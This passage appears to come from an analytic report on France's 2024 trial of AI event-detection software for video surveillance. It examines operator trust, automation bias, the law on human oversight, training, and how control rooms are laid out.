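The operators had also had little opportunity to learn how the system behaved. The prefecture had trained fewer than ten operators for the Olympics, and about twenty more for the Paralympics. Before the Games, it was hard to get police units to release people for training. During the tennis at Roland-Garros, the operator in charge of alerts had to adjust the thresholds several times before they made sense for police work.

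### What changed in Cannes

Staff opinion changed most clearly in Cannes. After the film festival in May 2024, the officers were very sceptical. The town wrote that the software had brought no real benefit and had tied up staff who could have been more useful elsewhere. By the end of the later events, including a marathon and a Christmas market, the officers said they were satisfied.

All the user organisations saw progress over the trial, which the Comité d’évaluation attributes to better settings, more experienced staff and better cooperation with the suppliers. In Cannes, both managers and officers said the drop in false alerts that followed the higher thresholds was decisive. The software had not learned from the town's cameras in the meantime.

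The work around the alerts had changed as well. Officers no longer had to keep the register by hand, and a better workstation let them do other tasks at the same time. A separate page showed whether the system had a technical fault, so they no longer had to wonder whether a lack of alerts meant the software had failed. Videtics set up an on-call service. The national police officer representing the interior ministry now knew the town and the staff, and everybody had more time to prepare.

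The alerts still contained many errors, but the people working with them said the results made more sense. At the Christmas market, the software detected soldiers' rifles and children's toy pistols. Neither called for a response, but an officer could see at once why the software had sent an alert. As with the drivers in the simulator, a false alert with an obvious cause may be better for trust than one that seems random.

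The town made all the changes at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. The later events were also easier. Officers covered the festival for thirteen days and nights, whereas the marathon took a few hours and the Christmas market closed at 8 p.m. Nine officers used the software at the festival but only two used it at the later events, so the satisfied officers may not have been the ones who were discouraged.

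Higher thresholds can also please operators by hiding the software's mistakes. The officers would notice the drop in false alerts within an hour, but might never notice additional misses. The software now detected the soldiers' rifles, which suggests that its weapon detection had improved and that it wasn't just sending fewer alerts. Nobody counted its misses for the other types of event.

### How far to believe the French opinions

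The groups were small and not randomly selected. SNCF authorised eleven people to work on the trial, eight of them video operators, and all eleven were volunteers. Volunteers are probably more curious about new software than their colleagues. If one of the five patrollers who voted for more trials had changed his mind, support would have fallen from 83% to 67%.

In Cannes, the rules reserved the software for municipal police officers, so the town's regular camera operators were not allowed to use it. The operators and their managers regretted this. The operators' skills would have made them good judges of whether the alerts added anything to ordinary camera work.

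Committee members talked to operators at work, during visits arranged with the operators' employers. The Comité d'évaluation doesn't say how many operators its members met. It describes the people it consulted as staff responsible for deploying the tools, including managers and those who handled procurement and data protection. Some of the staff who trusted the software had therefore helped to buy it. An adviser from the government's Olympic delegation, which wanted the trial to continue, also joined a few of the visits. In Cannes, a single committee member made both visits.

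Operators may also have known what their superiors hoped to hear. In September 2024 Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, told a committee of the National Assembly that he was very much in favour of renewing the trial. In its own statement, the prefecture calls the software "unanimously" a great advance, while the Comité d'évaluation describes the prefecture staff's reactions as fairly good but mixed. The operator who called the software the future and not the present is more believable because he said so in his employer's command room.

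The internal surveys came from companies that wanted to keep the software. The Comité d'évaluation reports their results but not the questions or, in RATP's case, the number of answers. Neither result measures trust in the alerts. An operator might want the trials to continue because the software works well, because it works badly and needs more time, or because she enjoys taking part in a project.

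Parliament also received a less detailed account of the praise. A summary published by the Sénat in 2025 says that users unanimously welcomed the technology, and cites this as one reason to prolong the trial. This is the opinion of the four organisations it lists as users: the prefecture, SNCF, RATP and the town of Cannes. The summary also found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the software permanent or abandoning it.

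The Cannes officers' change of mind is probably the most informative of these accounts. They had openly criticised the software when it worked badly, so their later approval is less likely to have been politeness. The mixed views on abandoned objects at SNCF are also credible, since they match the error rates.

The evidence includes no measure of what operators did. If they were losing trust, they would have taken longer to open the camera after a run of false alerts, or closed alerts without replaying the recording. The falling response rate at Willesden Green could be a sign of distrust, but supervisors there had other work and did not have to use the system. In France, SNCF's system recorded who handled and acknowledged each alert, and RATP kept the logs of its video management system for a year. If these records included timestamps, the companies could have checked whether operators responded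 more slowly after several false alerts in a row, and whether this was worse for abandoned objects than for intrusions. The Comité d’évaluation published no such analysis.

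## Whether operators depend on the software too much

An operator can depend on the software too much in two ways. She may accept a wrong alert, for example by reporting a gun when the picture shows an umbrella. She may also stop looking at cameras that have no alerts, and so miss a man on the railway track whom the software failed to detect. People usually discover the first mistake, because a guard arrives and sees the umbrella. They may never discover the second unless the man is hurt or a train driver reports him.

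Operators can act on a wrong alert or miss an event that the software did not flag, and a measure against one of these mistakes may not prevent the other. Checking every alert carefully protects against wrong alerts, but it leaves less time to watch the cameras that have raised no alert.

### How the two mistakes come about

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) reviews the research on both and explains them in terms of attention. When someone has several tasks and a machine handles one of them, she checks that one less often and spends the time on the others. The paper calls this *complacency* when it makes her miss the machine's failures. For an operator, it can begin with a reasonable choice. She skips the depot cameras one night because the software there has been accurate for weeks and there is a fight on the concourse, and after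 a while she skips them every night.

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's message instead of looking for information oneself. An operator who reads "weapon" before she opens the camera already has an explanation for the dark object in a man's hand. She may pass the alert on without looking, or look only until she sees something that fits. She may also look carefully and still accept a false alert, since some people in experiments saw information that contradicted the computer and followed the computer anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not remove them.

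Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to events shown on gauges. Some had a computer that announced the events and told them what to do. The computer was usually but not always right, and the students knew that the gauges were always right.

When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without a computer. When the computer gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

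The drop from 97% to 59% would probably differ in a command room. The students without a computer did so well because the gauges were in front of them, whereas an operator with hundreds of cameras misses most events with or without software. The wrong instructions are a closer match because an operator who gets an alert, like the students, can check better evidence just by looking at it.

An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, published in 1993, suggests when people stop looking. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while a computer watched the engines for faults. If the computer's reliability stayed the same, participants became much worse at noticing its failures after about twenty minutes than if its reliability kept changing. When watching the engines was their only task, they noticed the failures easily. (The twenty minutes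 belong to this simulator and don't rescue the sales claim about camera watching.)

By this account, operators who handle alerts alongside other work, as SNCF's did, are more at risk of depending too much on the software than those who do nothing else, like the officer on duty at the Cannes film festival. Software that works well everywhere may also be riskier than software that is visibly bad at some things, because operators who see mistakes are reminded to look for themselves.

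Operators lose little by no longer watching the depot cameras if they would hardly ever have seen anything on them. In a statement printed by the Comité d'évaluation, the regional transport authority Île-de-France Mobilités says that ordinary cameras only let staff verify an alarm they have received some other way, and don't let them detect events. If this were strictly true, operators who relied on the software would miss nothing they would have spotted without it. It is probably an exaggeration, since SNCF calls its operators "video patrollers" and patrolling the cameras is part of their job. Watching less would do the most harm at the few places that operators know to be trouble spots, and for events such as fights and thefts, which the French software does not detect.

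### Facial recognition alerts in Britain

The closest field evidence on wrong alerts comes from British police forces that use live facial recognition. Cameras film people walking past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If a face is similar enough to one on the watchlist, an officer sees the two images side by side and decides whether they show the same person.

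Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trial deployments in 2018 and 2019 for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They could follow 42 matches from the alert to the outcome:

| What happened | Matches |
|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers wanted to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
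| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

Officers did not obey every alert, because they rejected 16 of the 42. But they were wrong in 14 of the 22 cases in which they stopped someone. If all 16 rejections were right, which nobody verified, the software made at least 30 wrong matches and officers recognised 16 of them, about half. On that assumption, their judgement raised the share of correct matches from roughly one in five to a little over one in three, a modest improvement for a safeguard meant to protect people from the software's mistakes.

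Fussey and Murray criticised what they called a presumption to intervene. Officers were at the deployment to find people on the watchlist, so they normally responded to a match by stopping the person. Rejecting a correct match also lets a wanted person walk away, whereas a wrong stop may seem to waste only a few minutes. In some of the 14 wrong stops, officers may therefore have doubted the match and chosen to check it in person. The numbers don't show how often this happened and how often officers believed the software.

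Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes took up this question in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion in Digital Policing* (2021), which draws on the trials in London and South Wales. They argue that the technology depends on officers' discretion but also shapes it, as does the way police organise an operation. An officer on an ordinary patrol becomes suspicious of someone because of what she sees. With facial recognition, the suspicion starts with a list that somebody else compiled. The officer decides what to do about a match and can ignore it, but she would not have suspected the person without it.

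The software now makes far fewer mistakes. The Metropolitan Police's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 lists ten false alerts in 203 deployments, which scanned more than three million faces and led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed an alert, at most about 1% of the alerts were false. The force compiled these figures itself, and a match is easier to count as false when officers have established who the person is. Even so, the drop in mistakes since 2019 is too large for differences in counting to explain.

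The force says that an officer always decides whether to approach someone. This decision may get harder as the software improves. There were ten false alerts in 203 deployments, or about one in every twenty, so many officers will rarely or never have seen the software make a mistake. In February 2024 the software wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge. He told the BBC that officers held him for about twenty minutes, asked for his fingerprints, and let him go after he showed them a copy of his passport. Asking for identification after a match is reasonable, but if his account is right, the officers needed strong evidence to give up an identification based on two similar faces.

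### Why event alerts are different

Comparing two unfamiliar faces is harder than it seems. In an experiment David White and colleagues published in 2014, Australian passport officers wrongly accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. An operator checking whether there is a person between the rails can usually tell at a glance, and can also replay the recording and open the next camera. An officer with two face pictures may have nothing further to examine until she stops the person.

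Operators should therefore be less likely to wrongly accept most event alerts. The exceptions are alerts that hinge on a small or unclear detail. A crisp packet can look like a pistol, as it did in Baltimore County, and a person asleep on a bench can look like someone who has collapsed. For these alerts, the British experience is a better guide than the thousands of easy intrusion checks at RATP.

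The two systems also differ when they give no alert. Facial recognition replaces little that officers did before, because nobody could memorise a watchlist of several thousand faces and look for all of them in a crowd. Event detection looks for things that operators also look for themselves, such as people on the track. Facial recognition trials can therefore provide some evidence about wrong alerts, but hardly any about whether operators stop watching.

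### What French critics feared

The dispute in France began before the Olympics. In its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), adopted on 20 June, about a month before the opening ceremony, the national advisory commission on human rights (CNCDH) doubted that human control is much of a safeguard, because people tend to follow a computer's recommendations. The commission also argued that, because the software records every alert, an operator who dismisses one leaves evidence against herself if something happens later, whereas nobody can blame her for sending a patrol. It therefore expected operators to send teams out to verify alerts, and to end up carrying out the machine's instructions more than controlling it.

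The CNCDH considered the log useful in an experiment and did not want to abolish it. It asked the authorities to work out how an operator could keep real autonomy.

Claire Hédon, who as Defender of Rights heads an independent body that deals with discrimination and complaints about public services, raised a similar concern with the Comité d'évaluation. She asked how much freedom staff really had after receiving an alert, and what training they had been given on the tendency to trust such systems.

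On 10 January 2025, a representative of the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a civil liberties organisation, told committee members that operators might respond to the software's alerts and stop looking for dangerous situations themselves. This could happen even if they checked every alert perfectly. At the Cannes festival, an officer who received an alert every thirty seconds had no time to look for anything on his own. The LDH also feared that authorities would put fewer people on the ground once they had the software. Those authorities would then be relying on it too much, whatever their operators did.

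The organisations that used the software, and others that supported it, replied that a person checks each alert. Île-de-France Mobilités says an operator decides whether to validate an alert before deciding whether to send a team. The government's Olympic delegation says it favours human control, with the software as an aid to decisions. RATP's operators checked in pairs when in doubt. These answers address the CNCDH's concern but do little to address the LDH's, because a rule about checking alerts doesn't cover events for which the software raises no alert.

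### What the trial showed about following alerts

French operators dismissed almost all alerts, including all but 14 of RATP's 2,085 during the Olympics. These counts of alerts and interventions don't support the prediction that operators would send patrols just to be safe.

This is good evidence about the software of 2024, which mostly flagged benches, cleaning carts and maintenance workers. Operators who see such alerts all day have good reason to expect the next one to be unimportant too. The evidence is much weaker on how they would treat software whose alerts were right and important nine times out of ten. As facial recognition became more accurate, British officers got fewer chances to practise disbelieving it, and the same would happen to camera operators as their software improved.

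Operators may also dismiss alerts wrongly. An operator who has closed fifty alerts about workers in a tunnel may also close the fifty-first, which shows a trespasser in a similar jacket. This would be the opposite of over-reliance, but it would also result in few interventions.

The trial is also a weak test of the argument about the log. An operator will fear the log if she expects a manager to read it and hold a wrong dismissal against her. Officers at the Cannes festival had no individual logins at first, because the supplier had not planned for them, though they kept a register by hand. According to the Comité d’évaluation, RATP promised not to use the trial's images for disciplinary purposes, but that promise doesn't clearly cover the record of who dismissed which alert. Staff would learn how their employer uses the log from the first serious incident after a dismissed alert, and no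 such incident came up.

### Nobody measured whether operators stopped looking

The French trial did not measure how much operators relied on the software. Nobody counted how often they looked at a camera on their own initiative before and after the software began analysing it. Neither the finding that staff liked the software nor the number of alerts they handled shows how much they relied on it.

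The trial was a poor setting for studying whether operators depend on the software too much. RATP's alert operators worked in a separate room and Cannes used a dedicated workstation, so these operators had no routine camera patrols to neglect. Any over-reliance there would have been among colleagues in the main camera room who assumed that someone else was covering the platforms. SNCF's operators are more informative because they received alerts on the system they already used for patrols.

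SNCF and RATP may have had the data for a simple test of whether operators depended on the software. If SNCF's video management system recorded which cameras operators opened, the company could have checked whether they opened the analysed cameras less often once the analysis began, and whether any drop was larger than for similar cameras without analysis. RATP changed its selection of 250 to 300 cameras every two or three days, so it could have compared the same camera with and without the software. That comparison would work only if staff in its security control room knew which cameras were in the selection, because otherwise they wouldn't have known when they could rely on the software.

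If operators looked at a camera less often, that would not prove they relied on the software too much, because it might detect nearly everything there. The user organisations seldom measured what the software missed. The Comité d’évaluation had asked several times for a test on a sample of footage, but only some organisations ran one, and only occasionally.

The committee says finding missed events depends on operators noticing something the software did not report. This method fails if operators rely on the software too much. If they stop looking, they report no misses, and the software then appears to have none, which gives them even less reason to look.

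The absence of alerts can mislead an operator. On 30 July 2024 the Gare de Lyon had crowd problems that the software did not report, and SNCF later examined why. The software had worked as configured, but none of the cameras set up to detect crowd density could have detected the problems from what it had in view. An operator who took the lack of density alerts to mean that the station was fine would have been wrong, and nothing on her screen would have shown this. She would have needed to know which cameras were set up to detect crowd density and which part of the station they covered.

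### Keeping the ability to watch

The municipal police in Cannes had come to support the software by the end of the trial, but they still warned against relying on it. Their managers told the Comité d'évaluation that the town should "not automate everything". They wanted to require officers to check frequently, particularly for malfunctions, so that they would keep their skills.

Operators learn which doorway attracts trouble at midnight, and which camera shows the back stairs, by looking around when nothing has happened. An officer who opens a camera only when an alert names it will get to know only the seventeen cameras in the trial, and will mostly learn which objects cause false alerts. She may quickly recognise a pushchair that the software mistakes for a gun, but be slow to find a lost child in the old town. This loss of local knowledge would take months or years to appear, and no event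 in the trial lasted long enough to show it.

Skill at watching matters most when nobody has written a rule for what is happening. During the Olympics, a stone marten damaged fibre-optic cables several nights in a row. Not yet knowing the cause, the Paris police prefecture considered using an intrusion alert to find out when the culprit approached, but doubted that the law allowed it and could not have completed the paperwork in time. Staff identified the marten by going through the camera footage themselves. An alert might have found the right moment sooner, but someone would still have had to notice a small animal in a night-time picture.

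The weak point of the proposal from Cannes is that frequent checks take time. If an operator has to check every analysed camera as often as before, the software saves her no work. To save time, the video management system could show her a few randomly chosen cameras without alerts during each shift and prompt her to describe what she sees. She would get to know more of the network, and she might sometimes find that a zone has shifted or that a new kiosk blocks the view. She would rarely find a missed intruder this way, so staff would have to stage misses to learn how she responds to them.

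### What the law requires of the person at the screen

Under article 10 of France's 2023 law, the software may only draw attention to permitted events. An alert cannot by itself justify a decision about a person or a prosecution, and the people who use the software must keep control of it. The Conseil d'État, in its opinion on the bill, called this a principle of human primacy. When the Constitutional Council upheld the article in 2023, it counted this control among the safeguards that made the software acceptable.

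A decree also limits access to the alerts to individually authorised staff, who must first complete training in data protection and in how the software works. The organisation using the software must keep a register of who had access and what it did about each alert.

The rules don't specify what an operator must look at before she acts. The Conseil d'État has been stricter about parking fines. In November 2024 it ruled that if a fine relies on a device for locating vehicles and the driver disputes where the car was, the authority must verify that the photographs confirm the location. If no time-stamped photograph shows an identifiable car in its surroundings, the authority must accept any sufficiently argued challenge from the driver. An operator who sends a patrol after a glance at the alert text breaks no comparable rule, although her user organisation may have its own instructions.

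The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

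Article 14 contains a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. There is an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may consider the rule disproportionate. The exception therefore covers the uses in which a wrong identification can lead to an arrest. Neither the rule nor the exception concerns event detection of the French kind, because that software does not identify anyone. (The Act doesn't apply to British police either.)

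A second person helps less than one might expect. In a simulated cockpit study in 2000, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction or miss an event that the computer had not announced. Crew members can influence each other, so the word "separately" in the Act matters. RATP's pairs discussed doubtful pictures, which may help them interpret an unclear scene but is not an independent check. The Comité d'évaluation left open whether French user organisations should make joint checks more systematic.

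### Whether the European duties cover event alerts

The Comité d’évaluation thought the French software was probably not high-risk. It considered the Act's list of high-risk police uses, which includes systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim or committing an offence. The software might fall into this category, although an alert about someone on the track shows where the person is, without predicting anything about them. The committee then relied on an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk because they don't substantially influence decisions. In its view, the software merely improves the result of an activity that a human has already carried out.

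That is an odd description of an alert, since the operator has usually not looked at the camera before the alert arrives. Another part of the same exemption, for systems that do preparatory work for a human assessment, fits better. But both parts are hard to reconcile with supporters' argument for buying the software, which is that it detects events everyone would otherwise have missed. If it does, it strongly influences which people the police deal with, even though an operator makes the final decision.

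The committee's view does not bind a court or a regulator, so the classification remains uncertain. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. If event detection counts as high-risk, Articles 14 and 26 will apply to it from December 2027. Otherwise, those articles will not apply, and French law will set the human-control rules.

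When the committee reported, Article 4 of the Act also required every organisation using AI, regardless of the classification, to take measures to give its staff sufficient knowledge of AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making this a task for governments and the Commission instead, so organisations using AI need to check the amended wording before they rely on the article.

### Whether a few hours of training are enough

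Most French operators received between one and six hours of training. The Paris police prefecture's module covered how to set up each type of event and keep the log. It included nothing specific on ethics or civil liberties, which the prefecture said were part of every police officer's basic training. SNCF spent two of its six hours on ethics, though the decree did not require it. Suppliers usually trained a first group, who then taught their colleagues.

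These hours apparently satisfied French law, which sets no minimum. The AI Act doesn't set one either, so the training should be judged by whether it could give operators the abilities that Article 14 lists.

| What operators must be able to do | What the French trial offered |
|---|---|
| Understand the software's limits | Short technical instruction, and experience with false alerts |
| Stay aware of automation bias | No session that the committee describes as covering it |
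| Interpret an alert correctly | Replay and other cameras, but no mark showing the cause |
| Disregard an alert | Always possible |
| Stop the software | SNCF's operators could not switch off analysis of a camera themselves |

An hour of training is long enough to explain automation bias and to show operators the passenger whose head appears over the rails. It is less clearly enough for them to understand the software's limits, because these differ from camera to camera. Longer training would not help with the last row, because SNCF's operators had to ask an administrator to stop the analysis, though this may be legally sufficient.

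In the experiment with crews, training that focused on automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of events they missed when the computer gave no alert. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A course could therefore meet the legal requirement to make operators aware of the problem while doing little to help them notice events when the cameras give no alert.

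The content of training may matter more than the number of hours. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated process-control system, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to rare failures of a computer aid during training. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly. French operators got plenty of experience with false alerts on the job, but hardly any with misses. A trainer could provide experience with misses by playing recordings from the room's own cameras in which someone crosses the track and no alert appears.

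Critics and supporters both asked for more training. The CNCDH wanted everyone who watches the pictures to learn how such software works, and RATP's staff asked for more training on ethics and regular updates on the law. The Comité d’évaluation raised the possibility of compulsory, certified training for operators and their superiors, covering how staff should treat alerts. Including superiors makes sense given the argument about the log, because an operator can dismiss an alert freely only if her manager accepts that some dismissals will turn out to be wrong.

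According to a later amendment in the Assemblée nationale, Parliament specified when it debated the extension that the training must include certain modules. The amendment would apply the same requirement to shops using such software. Shopkeepers and their staff would be a harder case than police or railway operators, because they would have to serve customers while the software monitored the aisles. Participants in the 1993 experiment stopped noticing the computer's failures in that situation.

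## Where the AI screens sit and who works at them

An operator who gets alerts in the program she uses all day can open the neighbouring camera at once. An operator who gets them in a different room may have to phone a colleague who has access to that camera. In 2024, the four French user organisations each arranged this differently because of floor space, network security and the rules on who may see an alert. The Comité d’évaluation records no trial comparing the arrangements.

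### The same alert in four places

Suppose someone climbs into a closed area at ten in the evening and the software reports an intrusion.

At SNCF, alerts appear in the video management system at the operator's desk. She opens the camera, replays the last few seconds and can follow the intruder on any of 11,000 fixed cameras in the Paris region's stations. If she wants someone to go there, she calls security herself, so she doesn't have to explain the scene to a colleague who then has to find it again. SNCF's late shift began at 6 p.m. and the previous shift ended at 10:30 p.m., so the two overlapped when matches and concerts finished.

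RATP already used its ordinary cameras in its security control room, the duty office that manages passenger flows, and a coordination centre at the police prefecture. For the trial, it added a separate room with its own network and servers. An operator there checked the intrusion, then phoned the security control room to report the camera and the type of event. Staff in the control room opened the camera on their own system and decided whether to send a station agent or a security patrol. The two rooms used different recordings, which were kept for 24 hours on the trial's servers and at least 72 hours on the control room's ordinary system.

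At the Paris police prefecture, AI camera alerts appear on a dedicated console in a command room, where the operator sits with colleagues who direct patrols. But most of the cameras in the trial were not part of the city's permanent police network and ran on a separate video management system. An operator who wanted to see the next street through a camera on the permanent network presumably had to use another console.

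In Cannes, a municipal police officer sat alone in a room apart from the town's camera centre, at a workstation that showed the 17 cameras in the trial. The regular camera operators worked in the centre, where the system showed the town's other 980 cameras. Only the officer could see the AI alerts, but he had few views of the surrounding area, which the operators could see on their cameras.

| | SNCF | RATP | Paris police | Cannes |
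|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where alerts arrived | Usual video management system | Separate room | Dedicated consoles in command rooms | Separate room |
| Who checked them | Eight volunteer video operators | About thirty trained security staff | Fewer than ten trained operators at the Olympics, about twenty more at the Paralympics | Nine municipal officers, one per shift; later two |
| Main reason for the layout | Existing staff could handle the alerts | No space for more screens in the control room | Separation of video networks | Access for municipal police only |
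| Likely source of delay | Other work at the same desk | A second check in another room | Switching between systems | Asking colleagues for other cameras |

The last row is inferred from the layouts, because the committee gives no times for the individual steps. Even a short handover can matter, because someone walking at a normal pace covers about 80 metres in a minute, roughly the length of a Paris metro platform. If RATP's second check takes a minute, the intruder may be on a different camera by the time staff in the control room look.

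But the control room got only 14 of these calls in the twenty days of the Olympics. With so few calls, having the alert team in a separate room next door does little harm, as long as someone answers the phone quickly.

### Keeping the networks apart

Security partly explains why three of the four organisations kept the software away from their everyday systems. Detection software from an outside supplier could give attackers a way into a network that carries thousands of live camera feeds. The prefecture separated its video streams on instructions from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Cannes went further and blocked all communication between the detection server and the outside, so Videtics's staff had to travel to the town for maintenance.

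SNCF protected its network without moving its operators. It put a firewall around the trial's platform, kept operators out of Wintics's software, and sent only the short alert message to their usual system. A security audit of the platform still found several things to fix, some on the supplier's side. But SNCF's arrangement suggests that a user organisation can isolate the software and still show alerts at an operator's usual desk.

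Copying it would have been harder for the prefecture, because many of its cameras were temporary. Installing a permanent police camera in Paris takes about a year, from finding a spot to finishing the works. The trial's temporary cameras took a few days to install, but the prefecture acknowledges that their coverage was less fine. At the rowing site in Vaires-sur-Marne, it put up masts with their own power supply and had to remove them afterwards because the site is a protected natural area. At the Porte de Versailles exhibition centre, it used the site manager's own cameras inside the halls.

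Technicians also switched the software on for the prefecture's operators only three hours before an event and turned it off two hours after. Operators can hardly make a console part of their routine when it is off most of the week, wherever in the room it stands.

### Who may sit at the screen

A French decree allows only individually authorised members of certain services to see the alerts: the national police, the gendarmerie, the fire and rescue services, municipal police forces, and the internal security services of SNCF and RATP. A town's camera operators are often administrative staff without police status, so they are excluded. SNCF's video operators, who watch for intruders, could take part because they belong to one of the listed services, but operators in Cannes with much the same job could not.

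The town's main request was to include its camera operators. Its managers argue that these operators know the streets and the cameras, are used to long watches and may even be better trained for the work than police officers. Evidence from other control rooms supports the point about local knowledge, which accounts for much of an operator's effectiveness. Requiring officers to watch the screens also takes them off the street during big events, when a town most needs them there.

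The committee replies that watching these screens is police work. Whoever does it may trigger the use of force, and what they see may become evidence in court. Police officers also have a legal status with specific duties and safeguards, which an administrative employee lacks. This is a serious argument about accountability, but the camera centre's operators in Cannes already watched the town's ordinary cameras, where they could also see a crime and call a patrol. It isn't obvious why an "intrusion" alert should change the status a person needs, unless the concern is who can use the software. The town could address that by authorising and training operators individually, as it does with officers.

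Privacy is one reason to keep the group small, because an alert makes somebody look at a person whom nobody would otherwise have watched. Samarcq (2024), in *Les enjeux de protection des données personnelles liés aux tests et déploiements*, says data protection officers should therefore organise special training for operators.

The question of status will matter more if towns use the software every day. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or almost five full-time officers on France's 35-hour week, before holidays and illness. Valérie Pécresse, who heads the Paris region and its transport authority, wants the analysis in everyday use across the region's whole transport network, according to Clubic's *Valérie Pécresse veut tester la reconnaissance faciale dans les transports à Paris*. Even the RIPOST law does not allow that, and everyday use would need more than a temporary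 room with borrowed staff.

### What operators had on their desks

The prefecture's operators complained about having three interfaces. The committee doesn't name the three, but an operator needed at least the alerts, the separate video management system and a spreadsheet for the log. The command rooms already had many other programs, and the prefecture concluded that the software would be easier to adopt if it were built into those programs.

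Ergonomics and ease of use made up only 12% of the score in the interior ministry's tender for the products. They counted for 20% of the technical score, which made up 60% of the total, and price made up the other 40%. Even a product that is easy to use in a test may be awkward as the third program on a crowded desk.

The prefecture's operators asked for a sound alert, which is a simple fix for someone who works alone. In a command room, however, everyone would hear it, including a dispatcher listening to a patrol on the radio. The system could instead open the flagged camera automatically on a reserved screen. The operator could then notice the change from the corner of her eye, though she would still miss alerts when she left the desk.

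Besides adding typing, the spreadsheet made the times in the log less reliable. Operators typed in what they did about an alert after the event, and probably later still when they were busy, so the times were probably least reliable for the alerts that mattered most. The prefecture proposed a better arrangement, in which its electronic incident log would take the type and time of each alert directly from the software and the operator would add only what she saw and did.

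SNCF's operators wanted to pause the analysis on a camera themselves, instead of having to ask an administrator. (In its list of staff wishes, the committee says that switching a camera off even took a representative of the interior ministry.)

SNCF kept the settings out of operators' hands so that none of them could redraw a camera's zone and quietly point the software at a group of people it wasn't meant to watch. But pausing a camera is much less risky for the public than redrawing its zone, and the system could allow only pausing. The greater risk of a pause is that an operator forgets it and goes home without telling the next shift. Ending each pause automatically after half an hour and listing paused cameras on everyone's screen would largely prevent this.

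For its later events, Cannes gave the officer several screens and a dedicated window for recording how he had handled each alert. The officers came to think better of the software, mainly, they said, because it raised fewer false alerts. As far as the committee's account shows, they had not moved to the camera centre, so a change of room does not explain their better opinion.

### Should the software mark what it saw?

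Only technicians could see the marking that showed which part of the picture had triggered an alert. RATP was interested in showing it to operators too, while SNCF and Cannes preferred operators to look for themselves.

A box around the detected object would save the most time in a crowded picture. If the software reports an abandoned object in a station hall without marking it, the operator may have to compare a dozen bags, two bins and a cleaning cart. On an empty railway track she will usually see the person at once, so a box adds little. The object may have moved by the time she looks, so the box helps only if the system stores it with the recording, which SNCF's system did not do.

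Experiments on highlighting give some support to both companies. In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere With Visual Search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe had people look for targets hidden in visual noise. For some participants, a computer marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the other items. In the first experiment, the marks showed where a target might be and improved overall performance, but people with marks missed the unmarked targets more often than people without marks missed similar targets. In the second experiment, the marks gave information about what an item was, and they neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt detection. Eye-tracking showed that people with marks examined less of the picture in both experiments.

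Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) found something similar in *Target Cueing in Visual Search*, where participants looked for military targets in a simulated landscape. A cue on the display helped them find expected targets but made them more likely to overlook an unexpected target that was more important.

In a command room, the box might surround a cleaning cart while a suitcase stands unattended behind a pillar. An operator who looks only at the box will correctly dismiss the alert but miss the suitcase, so SNCF's worry is reasonable. However, the experiments only partly match the operator's job. Their participants had to search the whole picture, whereas an operator who opens an alert mainly has to decide whether one reported event is real. For that narrower task, the box may well do more good than harm, especially if the operator still checks the cameras at other times.

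Hiding the mark until the operator asks for it would be a sensible compromise. She looks at the picture first and presses a key if she can't find the cause of the alert within a few seconds. This lets her judge easy pictures without the mark's influence and saves time on hard ones. A user organisation could test this cheaply by showing operators recorded alerts with no mark, an immediate mark and a mark on request. The recordings would include some false alerts and some with a second object in view.

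The law might complicate this, because it limits an alert to indicating the permitted event. A box around a person could count as part of that indication or go beyond it. The committee treats marking as a design choice and raises no legal objection.

### What a control-room standard asks for

ISO 11064, the international standard for the ergonomic design of control centres, covers many of these decisions. Its topics include the arrangement of rooms, the layout of the control room, workstations, displays and the evaluation of the result. The first part, published in 2000, describes the design process. Designers should analyse the tasks before they fix the layout, involve the people who will work there, allow for human error, test and revise their plans, and record the reasons for their choices.

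The standard provides a method rather than a floor plan, so it doesn't settle whether alerts belong in the main room. If the user organisations had followed it, they would have had to ask what else the operator is doing when an alert arrives, which cameras she needs to check it, and whom she has to talk to. In Cannes, the answers would have favoured putting the alerts in the camera centre, because the officer needed pictures that only the centre had. At RATP, a separate room is easier to defend, because the operators could check neighbouring cameras themselves and seldom had to call anyone.

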